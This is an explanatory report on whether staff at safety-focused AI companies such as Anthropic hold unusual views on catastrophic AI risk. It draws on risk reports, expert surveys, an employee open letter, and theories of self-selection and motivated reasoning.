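# Self-selection and mission commitment among staff of safety-focused AI companies

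## What is being asked about people who work at safety-focused AI companies?

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff work with new models before the public does, so journalists, legislators and investors often ask them how dangerous AI is. Some of the answers are alarming. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger wrote this as a current employee. Anthropic, meanwhile, keeps building stronger models and has rated catastrophic risks from its own models as "low" or "very low".

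Outsiders have two reasons to question how much weight the judgments of staff at these companies deserve. First, people who choose to join or stay at an AI company may hold different beliefs about AI from everyone else. Second, staff who think their employer's strategy makes the world safer may judge its models too favorably. The first concern is mostly about how staff see AI in general and the second about how they see their own products, so the same person could be too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about their company's models.

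### The founding of Anthropic and the strategy it claims

A safety-focused company is a frontier AI company that gives reducing the dangers of AI as a main reason it exists. Anthropic is the main example. It states its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with US regulators ahead of a public share offering. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it legally must balance that purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of its board. Anthropic also warns investors in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

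The category of safety-focused companies has blurry boundaries. OpenAI, for example, has also described its mission as building AI that is safe and benefits everyone. The label is based on a company's stated purpose, so a company can qualify whether or not its models are safer than a rival's.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues for a new project, which would probably focus less on products and more on research. Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Amodei became chief executive, and his sister Daniela, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy, became president. At least nine other OpenAI employees had joined them by June, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124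 Million* (2021). In its funding announcement that May, Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company".

Amodei's explanation of the split has shifted somewhat over the years. In a Fortune interview, *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he described a group who believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that computing power alone would not give a model good values. In later interviews he has talked more about trust. The Decoder reported him saying that he left because he no longer believed OpenAI's leaders were sincere, not because of technical disagreements. Business Today (2026) quoted a similar remark from June 2026, that it is pointless to argue with people whose vision you do not share.

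On either account, the company began with self-selection, meaning that its staff differed from other AI researchers because of who chose to join. The founders selected themselves by their beliefs about AI and by their unfavourable view of a rival company's leaders.

The strategy is for careful developers to be among the leaders in AI rather than leave the lead to careless ones, on the view that powerful AI is coming whatever any single developer does. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, calls this "a calculated bet". Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) adds a scientific reason, which is that safety researchers need access to the strongest models because the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. The same essay concedes that safety-motivated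 research might speed up the spread of dangerous technology, and the company's critics say roughly this has happened.

Anyone who accepts this strategy has to believe both that AI is very dangerous and that this company handles the danger better than others would. Those beliefs are easy to confuse when a journalist asks an employee for "the risk".

### Three different estimates

Part of the apparent conflict between Hubinger's 10% and his employer's "very low" disappears once it is clear that the two answer different questions.

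A *general risk estimate* is a person's probability that AI, whoever builds it, causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Hubinger's figure is one, and so are Amodei's. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that there was "maybe 10% or 20%" chance of things going wrong. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that by 2025 he was giving 25% for things going "really, really badly". Even these numbers are hard to compare, since things can go really badly without human extinction.

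A *comparative estimate* is a person's view of how much safer or more dangerous the world is because their employer builds AI. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's post, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. By Coxon's account, Anthropic's staff understand the danger well but are racing to get there first because they expect no rival to behave as well as they would. Hubinger endorsed Coxon's description of the danger but stayed, which shows that two people can agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether working at Anthropic helps.

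An *own-model estimate* is the probability a staff member assigns to a particular model built by their employer causing serious harm. It is the estimate that matters most when a company decides whether to release a model.

Ana, an invented engineer at a safety-focused company, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next twenty years at 15%. She thinks it would rise to 16% if her employer shut down tomorrow, so she believes the company reduces the risk by one percentage point. She also thinks the model her team is about to release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. These estimates are consistent. The model may be too weak to do that much damage, however it behaved, and most of her 15% concerns systems that nobody has built yet, many of which will come from other companies.

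Her estimates do constrain one another, though. Suppose she expects the world's developers to release 300 frontier models over the twenty years. If each carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did so would be at most 300 in 10,000, or 3%. The other 12 points of her estimate must come from later models that are far more dangerous than the present one, or from harm caused by many systems acting together rather than by any single model. If Ana expects far more dangerous models, she should also expect someone's risk estimates for their own company's models to rise steeply at some point, and she ought to be able to say roughly what would make her raise hers. If she keeps giving 1 in 10,000 for each release while the models grow much more capable, it is fair to ask why her estimate has stayed so low.

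### Where staff judgments enter risk assessment

Staff judgments matter beyond social media because they also go into the documents and decisions that are supposed to keep the risk low.

Staff judgments are most visible in company risk reports, in which a developer argues publicly about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). These reports contain many test results, but people have to decide what the results mean. In the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about sabotage by a model starts from prior expectations, which rest partly on the company's experience with earlier models. The final ratings are also judgments, and they can change. In a later system card (the document that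 accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low rather than very low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

Staff also help to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, a level of ability at which the company's own policy calls for more caution. Anthropic has such a policy, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Business Today (2026) reported that the February 2026 version includes doing the work of large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speeding it up, among the abilities the company treats as especially risky. No instrument can directly measure whether a model is close to that. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were no longer informative for Claude Opus 4.6 because models had reached the top of the scale. According to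 the *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

The key question in that survey was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. Five of the 16 participants first chose a higher answer. Anthropic wrote to them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had come to doubt the model more on reflection. It then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly.

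METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it judged the evidence in the report inadequate. It relied largely on outside evidence, including months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Some of the problems with the report's evidence were unrelated to employees' loyalty. For example, an answer of "below 50%" covers both 49% and one in a million. Other features might have biased the answers. The survey's main table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see", and Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of them.

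Staff do not always give reassuring answers when asked what a model can do. Anthropic surveyed 18 people internally for its April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software, according to an online summary of the card, *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*.

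Expert surveys of general AI risk raise the question in a third way. The research group AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers in 2022. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI, Nolan reported. The narrower event got the higher estimate, so a question's wording can double the answer, apart from any effect of who responds. People who run such surveys must also decide whether to include company staff. Including them brings in any effects of selection and loyalty, but excluding them loses the people who have worked with the newest models.

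Finally, analysts who build quantitative risk models need probabilities, and for events that have never happened, these often have to come from somebody's judgment. Small errors in those judgments can compound. Suppose a model multiplies the chance that an AI system has a harmful tendency (10%), the chance that safeguards miss it (20%) and the chance that the resulting harm is catastrophic (5%), giving 0.1%. If staff supplied all three figures and each is half what it should be, the right answer is 0.8%, eight times as high, even though no single figure looks unreasonable.

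### Why staff might differ from outsiders

If staff at safety-focused companies do report seeing risk differently from other people, one explanation could be that they don't mean what they say. According to Axios, many readers took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for "fear marketing" ahead of a share sale. But insincerity is hard to reconcile with Amodei giving similar odds in 2023, or with the 10% to 20% chance of extinction estimated by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher who had left Google. If the statements are mostly sincere, three explanations remain, which can all be true at once.

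One is selection: who joins, and who leaves. The departure of staff, or attrition, matters as much as hiring, because the average view inside a company changes whenever the leavers differ from the stayers. Another is what people learn once they are inside, from unreleased models, failed tests and colleagues who have thought about the problem for years. The remaining one is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach. An employee might want to believe that their work is important, or that it does no harm. (Psychologists have a theory of how such wishes change beliefs, cognitive dissonance, in which people relieve the discomfort of a conflict between belief and conduct by changing the belief.)

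A single observation often fits several explanations. For example, Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that among AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Perhaps senior people joined early, when a small company with an unusual mission attracted mainly people who were already worried. They may know more about what the models can do. Or years spent on a mission may have made the danger it addresses seem greater to them.

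Only motivated reasoning is necessarily a bias. People should change their minds when they learn something, although what they hear at work can be one-sided. Selection can distort an average even when every individual reasons well. Suppose 100 careful, honest engineers weigh the same unclear evidence about whether a company makes the world safer. Their estimates of its effect on risk are spread evenly from an increase of five percentage points to a decrease of five. If the 30 with the most favourable estimates take jobs there, a survey of staff would find an average estimate of a 3.5-point decrease, while the average among all 100 engineers is zero.

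Staff members' motives can bias different risk estimates in different directions. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic acknowledged that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development" in expecting rapid progress. That bias would make AI look more powerful and would probably raise an estimate of the general risk from AI. Fondness for one's own company would lower an estimate of the risk from that company's models. A staff member could have both biases, and correcting all of that person's estimates in the same direction would make one of them less accurate.

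How outsiders should treat a staff member's estimate also depends on why staff differ from other people. If staff have seen more evidence, outsiders should move their own estimates towards those of staff. If the difference comes from selection, the staff average needs correcting, but each person's reasons are no weaker. If it comes from motivated reasoning, outsiders have grounds to discount the judgment itself, especially if the person would lose something by reaching the other answer.

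## Do AI company staff hold unusual views on catastrophic risk?

Researchers have several times asked AI company staff and other experts the same questions, and the two groups have mostly given similar answers. But few participants worked at frontier AI companies, and the studies compared views on how fast AI will improve rather than whether it will cause a catastrophe. Individual employees such as Hubinger have published general risk estimates far above those of most experts, but it is hard to tell whether they are typical of their colleagues.

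### Forecasts of AI progress

The largest direct comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members have answered forecasting questions about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds, in which the 339 participating experts included 76 people from the AI industry, 76 computer scientists, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. They forecast outcomes such as AI's score on a very hard mathematics test, the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide, and the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist by 2030 (the median forecast was 18%).

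Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of expert groups on every question with a clear bearing on AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. They considered this close to what chance would produce, and thought it cast doubt on the popular idea that AI company employees expect faster gains than other experts do. Chance alone would produce about 20 such differences, but the extra 12 don't mean much because many of the comparisons overlap. The same people forecast the same quantity for several different years, so one quirk of the sample can produce several significant differences.

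The makeup of the industry group is a bigger weakness. Only 20 of the 76 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. If all 20 expected faster progress than the typical expert and the other 56 answered like everyone else, about 63% of the industry group would be above the expert median, compared with 50% of any other group. A standard test on groups of this size would miss that difference more than half the time. So the panel's result is compatible with frontier company staff holding quite unusual views. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between subgroups have less statistical power.

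Staff of the top AI companies were about 40% as likely as other invitees to answer the first survey, making up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. The researchers corrected for this by giving the staff who did answer more weight, which works only if they think like those who didn't. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. The researchers counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety as part of this group. Reducing the group's weight barely changed the overall results.

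In one of the panel's best-known questions, experts divided their probability among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, where "rapid" means roughly that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at most mental and physical tasks. On average they gave the rapid scenario 23%. The wording was awkward because the researchers asked them to predict which scenario the average panel member would choose in 2030, which isn't quite the same as asking what they themselves expected to happen. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, revised its report after a critic explained the error in how it had presented the answers.

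Even so, the leaders of frontier AI companies seem unusual on this subject. Murphy and colleagues collected their public predictions, which put human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older survey of 2,778 AI researchers, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, produced a median date of 2047 for AI outperforming humans at all tasks. Unusual views can still be right, and Murphy and colleagues note that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, both the experts and a group of forecasters with excellent track records greatly underestimated how far AI would get by 2025.

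Karger and colleagues also ran their own comparison between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of very accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. They chose the company staff at random from researchers and engineers at firms that develop leading models and at well-funded start-ups. Every group rated rapid progress by 2030 as the least likely of the three scenarios. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average, and the middle half of the AI experts gave it between 5% and 20%, very close to the economists' range.

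The groups disagreed more about consequences. When Karger and colleagues told respondents to assume rapid progress, the median AI expert forecast economic growth of 5.3% a year in the late 2040s and the median economist 3.5%. People can agree on how capable AI will be and still disagree about what it will do to the world, so it is risky to infer their views on catastrophe from their views on progress.

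The "AI experts" in these results are the 27 company staff and the 25 policy researchers combined. If the two groups leaned in opposite directions, the combined figure would not show it. The sample is also unlikely to be typical. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted (3%) finished the survey, which took about eight hours. Engineers working to release a model probably wouldn't spend a full working day on economic forecasts, even at $100 an hour.

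### Interviews with company and academic researchers

Interviews have revealed a clearer divide. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about whether AI will come to do AI research by itself. Such an AI might build a better successor, which would build a better one still, in a runaway process called an intelligence explosion. Seven of the 25 worked at a frontier AI company, four had left one, nine were academics and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

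Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. The academics more often saw major obstacles that only conceptual breakthroughs could remove, and the four former company researchers had mixed views. The researchers at frontier companies all reported regular discussions at work about AI improving itself. One said that the company's leaders raised the subject unprompted and encouraged staff to think about it. A PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem.

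Some interviewees at the companies explained the gap by saying that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. A former company researcher thought it arose mainly because staff had watched the models improve for years and had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. Sceptics pointed out that AI companies answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate. According to one PhD student, an academic who brings up an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", so some academics may take the idea more seriously than they let on.

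The divide was narrower on whether automated AI research is dangerous. Twenty of the 25 interviewees counted it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least four of the nine academics must have agreed. The least concerned interviewees were mostly academics, but they generally accepted that AI might come to improve itself and doubted only that progress would be explosive.

With seven company researchers, one person changing their mind would shift the company result by 14 percentage points. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and don't claim that the 25 who accepted are representative. They found ten of the 25 through their own professional contacts or other interviewees' recommendations, and some of the contacts came from a training programme for AI alignment researchers. People who already worried about AI therefore probably had a better chance of being invited. Only one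 author identified the themes in the transcripts. The team used Claude, a product of one of the companies under study, to sort interviewees into categories for the charts that compare groups.

### From fast progress to catastrophe

Someone who expects AI to improve very fast may still expect it to go well. To have a high overall estimate of risk, a person must also think that powerful AI will be hard to control or easy to misuse, that safeguards won't keep up, and that the resulting harm will be enormous. Company staff could be more confident than academics that progress will be fast without being more pessimistic about these other questions.

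The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the expert panel's estimates of catastrophic risk depend on the speed of AI progress. In the ninth round, in May and June 2026, panel members estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

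Suppose two groups of people both accept those two figures, but the first thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress and the second thinks there is a 60% chance. If slow progress is the only alternative, the first group's overall risk estimate is 3.6% (20% of 10% plus 80% of 2%), and the second group's is 6.8%. Although the second group considers rapid progress three times as likely, its risk estimate is less than twice as high. Nobody who accepts those figures could reach an estimate of 25%, because even someone certain of rapid progress would estimate only 10%. A person with a very high estimate must therefore disagree with the typical panel member about what powerful AI would do once it existed.

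The published highlights of the ninth round give a single median for all experts, so they don't show whether the panel's industry members were more worried than the rest. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 1% chance of the catastrophe by 2030 and 5% by 2050. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade is higher than either figure, even though extinction is a much worse event, so Hubinger is far from the middle of this panel.

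Saying that one group is "more worried about AI" than another means little without naming the event, because people who give a high probability for one kind of harm may not do so for another. The researchers also asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

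### Unusual compared with whom?

Whether staff views seem unusual also depends on the comparison group. Machine learning researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey typically gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety, the median estimate for extinction or human disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. These outcomes differ slightly, but hardly enough to explain a fivefold gap. If a safety-focused company recruits heavily from the AI safety field, its staff's estimates may be high for machine learning researchers but typical of people who work on AI safety. Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" would be about average among the 59 leaders.

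In another 2026 survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. The other 97% don't necessarily think the risk is negligible. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something likelier, such as false information or job losses. Because the 3% is a share of researchers and not an estimate of probability, comparing it with the probability Anthropic's staff give for extinction wouldn't show whether their views are unusual.

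In 2021, Rob Bensinger surveyed people concerned with the long-term risks of AI and marked their affiliations in the results. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because Anthropic was founded that same year and most people who work at frontier AI companies today joined later.

### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

For lack of good surveys, many people have treated an open letter as a kind of opinion poll. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, warning of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

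*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from that day, has 1,134 signatures. Anthropic staff account for 533 of them (47%), OpenAI staff for 330, Google staff for 191 and Meta staff for 62. These companies differ greatly in size, so signing rates are more informative than totals. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes rates that Andrew Trask calculated from the number of people listed under each company on LinkedIn. The table divides akrolsmir's totals by the same headcounts and adds a second headcount for OpenAI.

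| Company | Signatures on 28 July | Headcount | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 (LinkedIn) | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 (LinkedIn) | 3.2% |
| OpenAI | 330 | about 4,500 (press) | 7.3% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (LinkedIn, "Google / DeepMind") | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | no comparable figure | unknown |

The two headcounts for OpenAI are far apart. *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organisation chart last updated on 16 July, gave roughly 4,500 employees. But Fortune (2026) had already reported about 4,500 in March, along with a plan to grow to about 8,000, so the July figure was probably out of date. LinkedIn's count is probably too high, since it depends on what people write in their own profiles. OpenAI's true signing rate is probably between 3.2% and 7.3%.

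If LinkedIn's count is right for Anthropic, Anthropic's staff signed at between 1.3 and 3 times the rate of OpenAI's. The higher ratio is more plausible, because whatever inflates LinkedIn's count for one company probably inflates it for the other. If LinkedIn overstated both by the same proportion and OpenAI really had 4,500 staff, Anthropic would have about 2,400 and a signing rate of 22%, still three times OpenAI's.

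Google's rate is the least reliable. Its signers include Google Cloud staff and many kinds of software engineers, but the headcount used to calculate the rate is far too small to cover all of Google. The rate for Google as a whole must be lower than 1.9%, and the rate for Google DeepMind alone could be higher or lower. Meta's rate has the same problem because many of its employees don't work on frontier AI.

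So Anthropic's staff were probably the most willing to sign, as one would expect if a safety-focused company attracts people who worry about AI. But signing doesn't show how worried they are, because people with very different risk estimates had reason to sign. In the comments that akrolsmir collected, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but called having the option to slow down a "no-brainer". Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that slowing AI could do more harm than good, but signed because any attempt should be well planned. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, described building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them as "insane and suicidal".

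All four count equally in a signing rate. In thezvi's view, this was partly deliberate, because the wording let people sign without accepting any particular account of the danger. Preparing to slow down is a kind of insurance, and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could want it as sincerely as someone who puts it at 50%. Readers also can't infer anyone's comparative estimate from a signature. Hubinger and Coxon both signed but came to opposite conclusions about staying at Anthropic.

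Signing also carried little professional risk. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders had signed, as had OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter publicly. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the company had helped to shape the letter's language. An employee who signs a letter that the chief executive has already signed is unlikely to get into trouble and might even make a good impression. The signature would be better evidence of strong belief if the employer had opposed the letter.

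In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies' leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Engadget counted more than 450 signatures and reported that about half the signers had withheld their names. Only 267 of the 1,134 signers of the July letter (24%) did so. The letters differed in topic and mix of companies, but the lower share is what one would expect if people felt safer signing alongside their bosses.

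Almost 400 of the February signatures came from Google, several times as many as from OpenAI. By July OpenAI was well ahead of Google. The ranking probably depends on a letter's subject and on who circulates it among staff, since concern about AI at either company is unlikely to have changed that much in five months.

Not signing is just as hard to interpret. Around 90% of the people listed at Anthropic on LinkedIn did not sign the letter on the first day. Some of them surely disagreed with it, but others may not have seen it, may avoid petitions on principle, or may have thought it too weak.

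### Are senior staff more worried?

Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority would be important if it were true across the industry, because senior staff decide on model releases. But the claim comes from one research leader at one company, who is well placed to hear what senior colleagues think but probably hears less from junior staff at other companies.

The letter offers some support. The signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and much of Anthropic's leadership, and thezvi observed that the best-known people at these companies signed at a far higher rate than staff overall, which Trask's figures put at 4%. However, thezvi also thought that the organisers had concentrated on prominent staff. They had good reason to, since a chief scientist's name attracts more press coverage than a junior engineer's. Senior people can also speak with less fear for their careers,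 so junior engineers might be just as worried but never say so in public.

A company researcher told Field and colleagues that leaders raised these worries on their own. This gives Marks's claim a little more support, but it is evidence only of what leaders talk about. To test the claim, researchers would need to ask junior and senior staff at the same company the same question anonymously, and account for many senior staff having joined when the company was small.

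### The missing survey

No one has published a representative survey of risk estimates among frontier AI company staff, broken down by company. The three studies that compared current company staff with other people included at most 54 staff in total: 20 in the expert panel, 27 in Karger and colleagues' survey (some of them at start-ups) and seven in the interviews. These staff worked at many different companies, and none of the published comparisons reports results for Anthropic staff separately. A researcher would need answers from about 360 randomly chosen staff to estimate even a simple percentage to within five points at a company of 5,567 people.

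Such a survey would have to ask separately for the general risk estimate, the comparative estimate and the own-model estimate, and ask outside experts at least the general question in the same words. It would also need the company's cooperation, since only the company has a full staff list. Anthropic already surveys small groups of employees about what its models can do. It would cost very little to ask a few hundred employees how dangerous they think AI is and have an outside organisation collect the answers anonymously.

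## Why could choosing an employer select for both high and low risk estimates?

Until someone runs such a survey, theories of how people choose employers are the best guide to what it might find. Psychologists and economists developed these theories with banks, police forces and welfare offices in mind. They also apply fairly well to a safety-focused company, where a job's appeal depends partly on how dangerous a candidate thinks AI is and partly on whether they think the company reduces that danger.

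### People who fit, and people who leave

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that "the attributes of people ... are the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior" (quoted in Jackson and Chung, 2008, *The People Make the Place Complicated*). People apply to organisations whose values they share (attraction), organisations hire applicants who resemble the existing staff (selection), and employees who don't fit leave (attrition). Repeating this cycle makes the staff more alike. Founders start the cycle, so their outlook can persist long after the company has stopped depending on them.

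If Schneider was right, Anthropic's later staff should increasingly share its founders' worry about AI and their confidence in their own approach.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Schneider, Smith and colleagues, in *Personality and organizations*, studied about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations and found that managers in the same organisation had relatively similar personalities. That fits the theory but doesn't show which step was responsible. Billsberry (2004), in *ASA Theory*, tested attraction directly by comparing the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of the companies' staff and senior managers. Once Billsberry allowed for the kind of work people wanted, applicants' values were no closer to those of the company they had chosen. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Do People Make the Place*, participants chose between two job offers,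 and the results only weakly supported the attraction step.

Billsberry reviews a study of 939 bank executives that gives some support for attrition. The more an executive differed from the rest of the top team, the more likely they were to leave. But the differences were in things like age and education, not values. Jackson and Chung say that people sort themselves by visible social characteristics as well as by psychology. A company could therefore recruit people with very similar backgrounds who still disagree about AI.

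If AI researchers behave like Billsberry's applicants, they decide to work on machine learning and then go wherever they can get a good job. Selection would then make the staff of all AI companies differ from the public, but it wouldn't make Anthropic's staff differ from OpenAI's. But a study of utilities is unlikely to find mission commitment, because few people have strong views about which electricity supplier is better for humanity.

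### Less pay for a shared mission

Pay plays a small part in Schneider's theory but is central to *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), by the economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak. In their model, a worker's effort determines how likely a project is to succeed. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus for success. Some workers care only about the money, while others also get satisfaction from the project's success if they share the employer's mission.

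Suppose success is worth 1 unit to the employer. In a simple version of the model, the most profitable bonus for a worker who cares only about money is 0.5, and the project succeeds 50% of the time. If a worker gets satisfaction worth 0.4 from success, the best bonus falls to 0.3 and the success rate rises to 70%. The employer pays less and gets more effort, while the worker gets satisfaction that a company with a different mission couldn't offer. Both gain from the match, so workers tend to end up at organisations whose missions they share.

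In this model, therefore, someone who accepts a low salary when better offers are available probably believes in the mission. That test is hard to apply to Anthropic today. The company spent $1.7 billion on its employees in a single quarter, about $107,000 per worker each month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). When it went public in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees held shares worth a combined $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*), an average of nearly $44 million each. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) put at least 400 early hires at $100 million or more.

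Selection depends on what people expected when they joined and what they could have earned elsewhere. An engineer who left an established company for Anthropic in 2021 took shares in a start-up that might have failed. Besley and Ghatak's model could fit that engineer well, even if the shares later made them rich. It fits someone who joined in 2026 less well, unless they turned down a higher offer from a rival.

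Pay and mission can also attract the same person, since someone who wants to fund good causes has an unselfish reason to want a high salary. Fore reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

Generous pay also doesn't necessarily drive out motivated people. In an experiment reported in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee offered career benefits to a random subset of potential recruits during a national recruitment drive for nurses in Zambia. The less talented applicants attracted by the offer cared less about helping others, but the more talented ones were just as public-spirited. If AI company recruits are similar, a company that hires only the strongest applicants could pay well without losing much commitment. However, the prospect of a better nursing career is much less tempting than tens of millions of dollars.

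### When both extremes apply

Schneider's cycle makes staff more alike. *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (Prendergast, 2007) showed that self-selection can instead make staff more different, because a public agency may attract both the people its leaders most want and those they least want.

The 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* uses a welfare office as one of its examples. Suppose the office wants strict officials who check every claim carefully. Strict people apply because they want claims checked. People who sympathize strongly with claimants also apply, because they can approve claims that a stricter official would refuse. People with no strong feelings either way have little to gain except the wage, so they stay away if it is modest.

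At a safety-focused company, the corresponding extremes would be people who think its strategy is humanity's best chance and people who think the strategy is reckless and hope to restrain the company from inside. Their comparative estimates would differ widely, but both groups would probably have high general risk estimates, since someone who thinks AI is harmless has little reason to care who builds it.

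Prendergast's result depends on applicants caring about what happens, no matter who does it. The draft gives the example of a pacifist who joins the army in wartime because a replacement would kill more people. In Besley and Ghatak's model, workers care about their own involvement, so the pacifist would not join. People who fear AI probably include both kinds. One engineer may reason that somebody will take the job anyway, while another won't help build the technology even if refusing makes no difference.

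Staff also need enough discretion to act on their views. The draft contrasts welfare officers with clerks at an American motor vehicle office, who mostly process forms and so have little room to pursue a cause. In an AI company, researchers who design safety tests have more discretion than accountants, so the extremes should be more common among them.

Two of the model's other assumptions fit AI companies less well. In the model, the employer can't tell what applicants want and hires among them at random, whereas AI companies interview candidates at length and can read what they have written online. A candidate who has publicly called the company reckless may not be hired, though one who kept that opinion private might be. The model also assumes that no one refuses a job on principle, because people with strong feelings always want to influence the result from inside. Above a certain wage,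 everybody applies and the staff become a random sample of the labour market. Anthropic's pay is presumably high enough to tempt almost anyone who cares mainly about money, but some people who fear AI do refuse such jobs on principle, so even enormous salaries won't produce a random sample.

### The unilateralist's curse

People who join an AI company for the good of the world have judged, on uncertain evidence, that the company does more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines what happens when several well-meaning people each make a judgment like this and any one of them can act alone. A harmful act will then happen if even one of them mistakenly thinks it is beneficial. The problem resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

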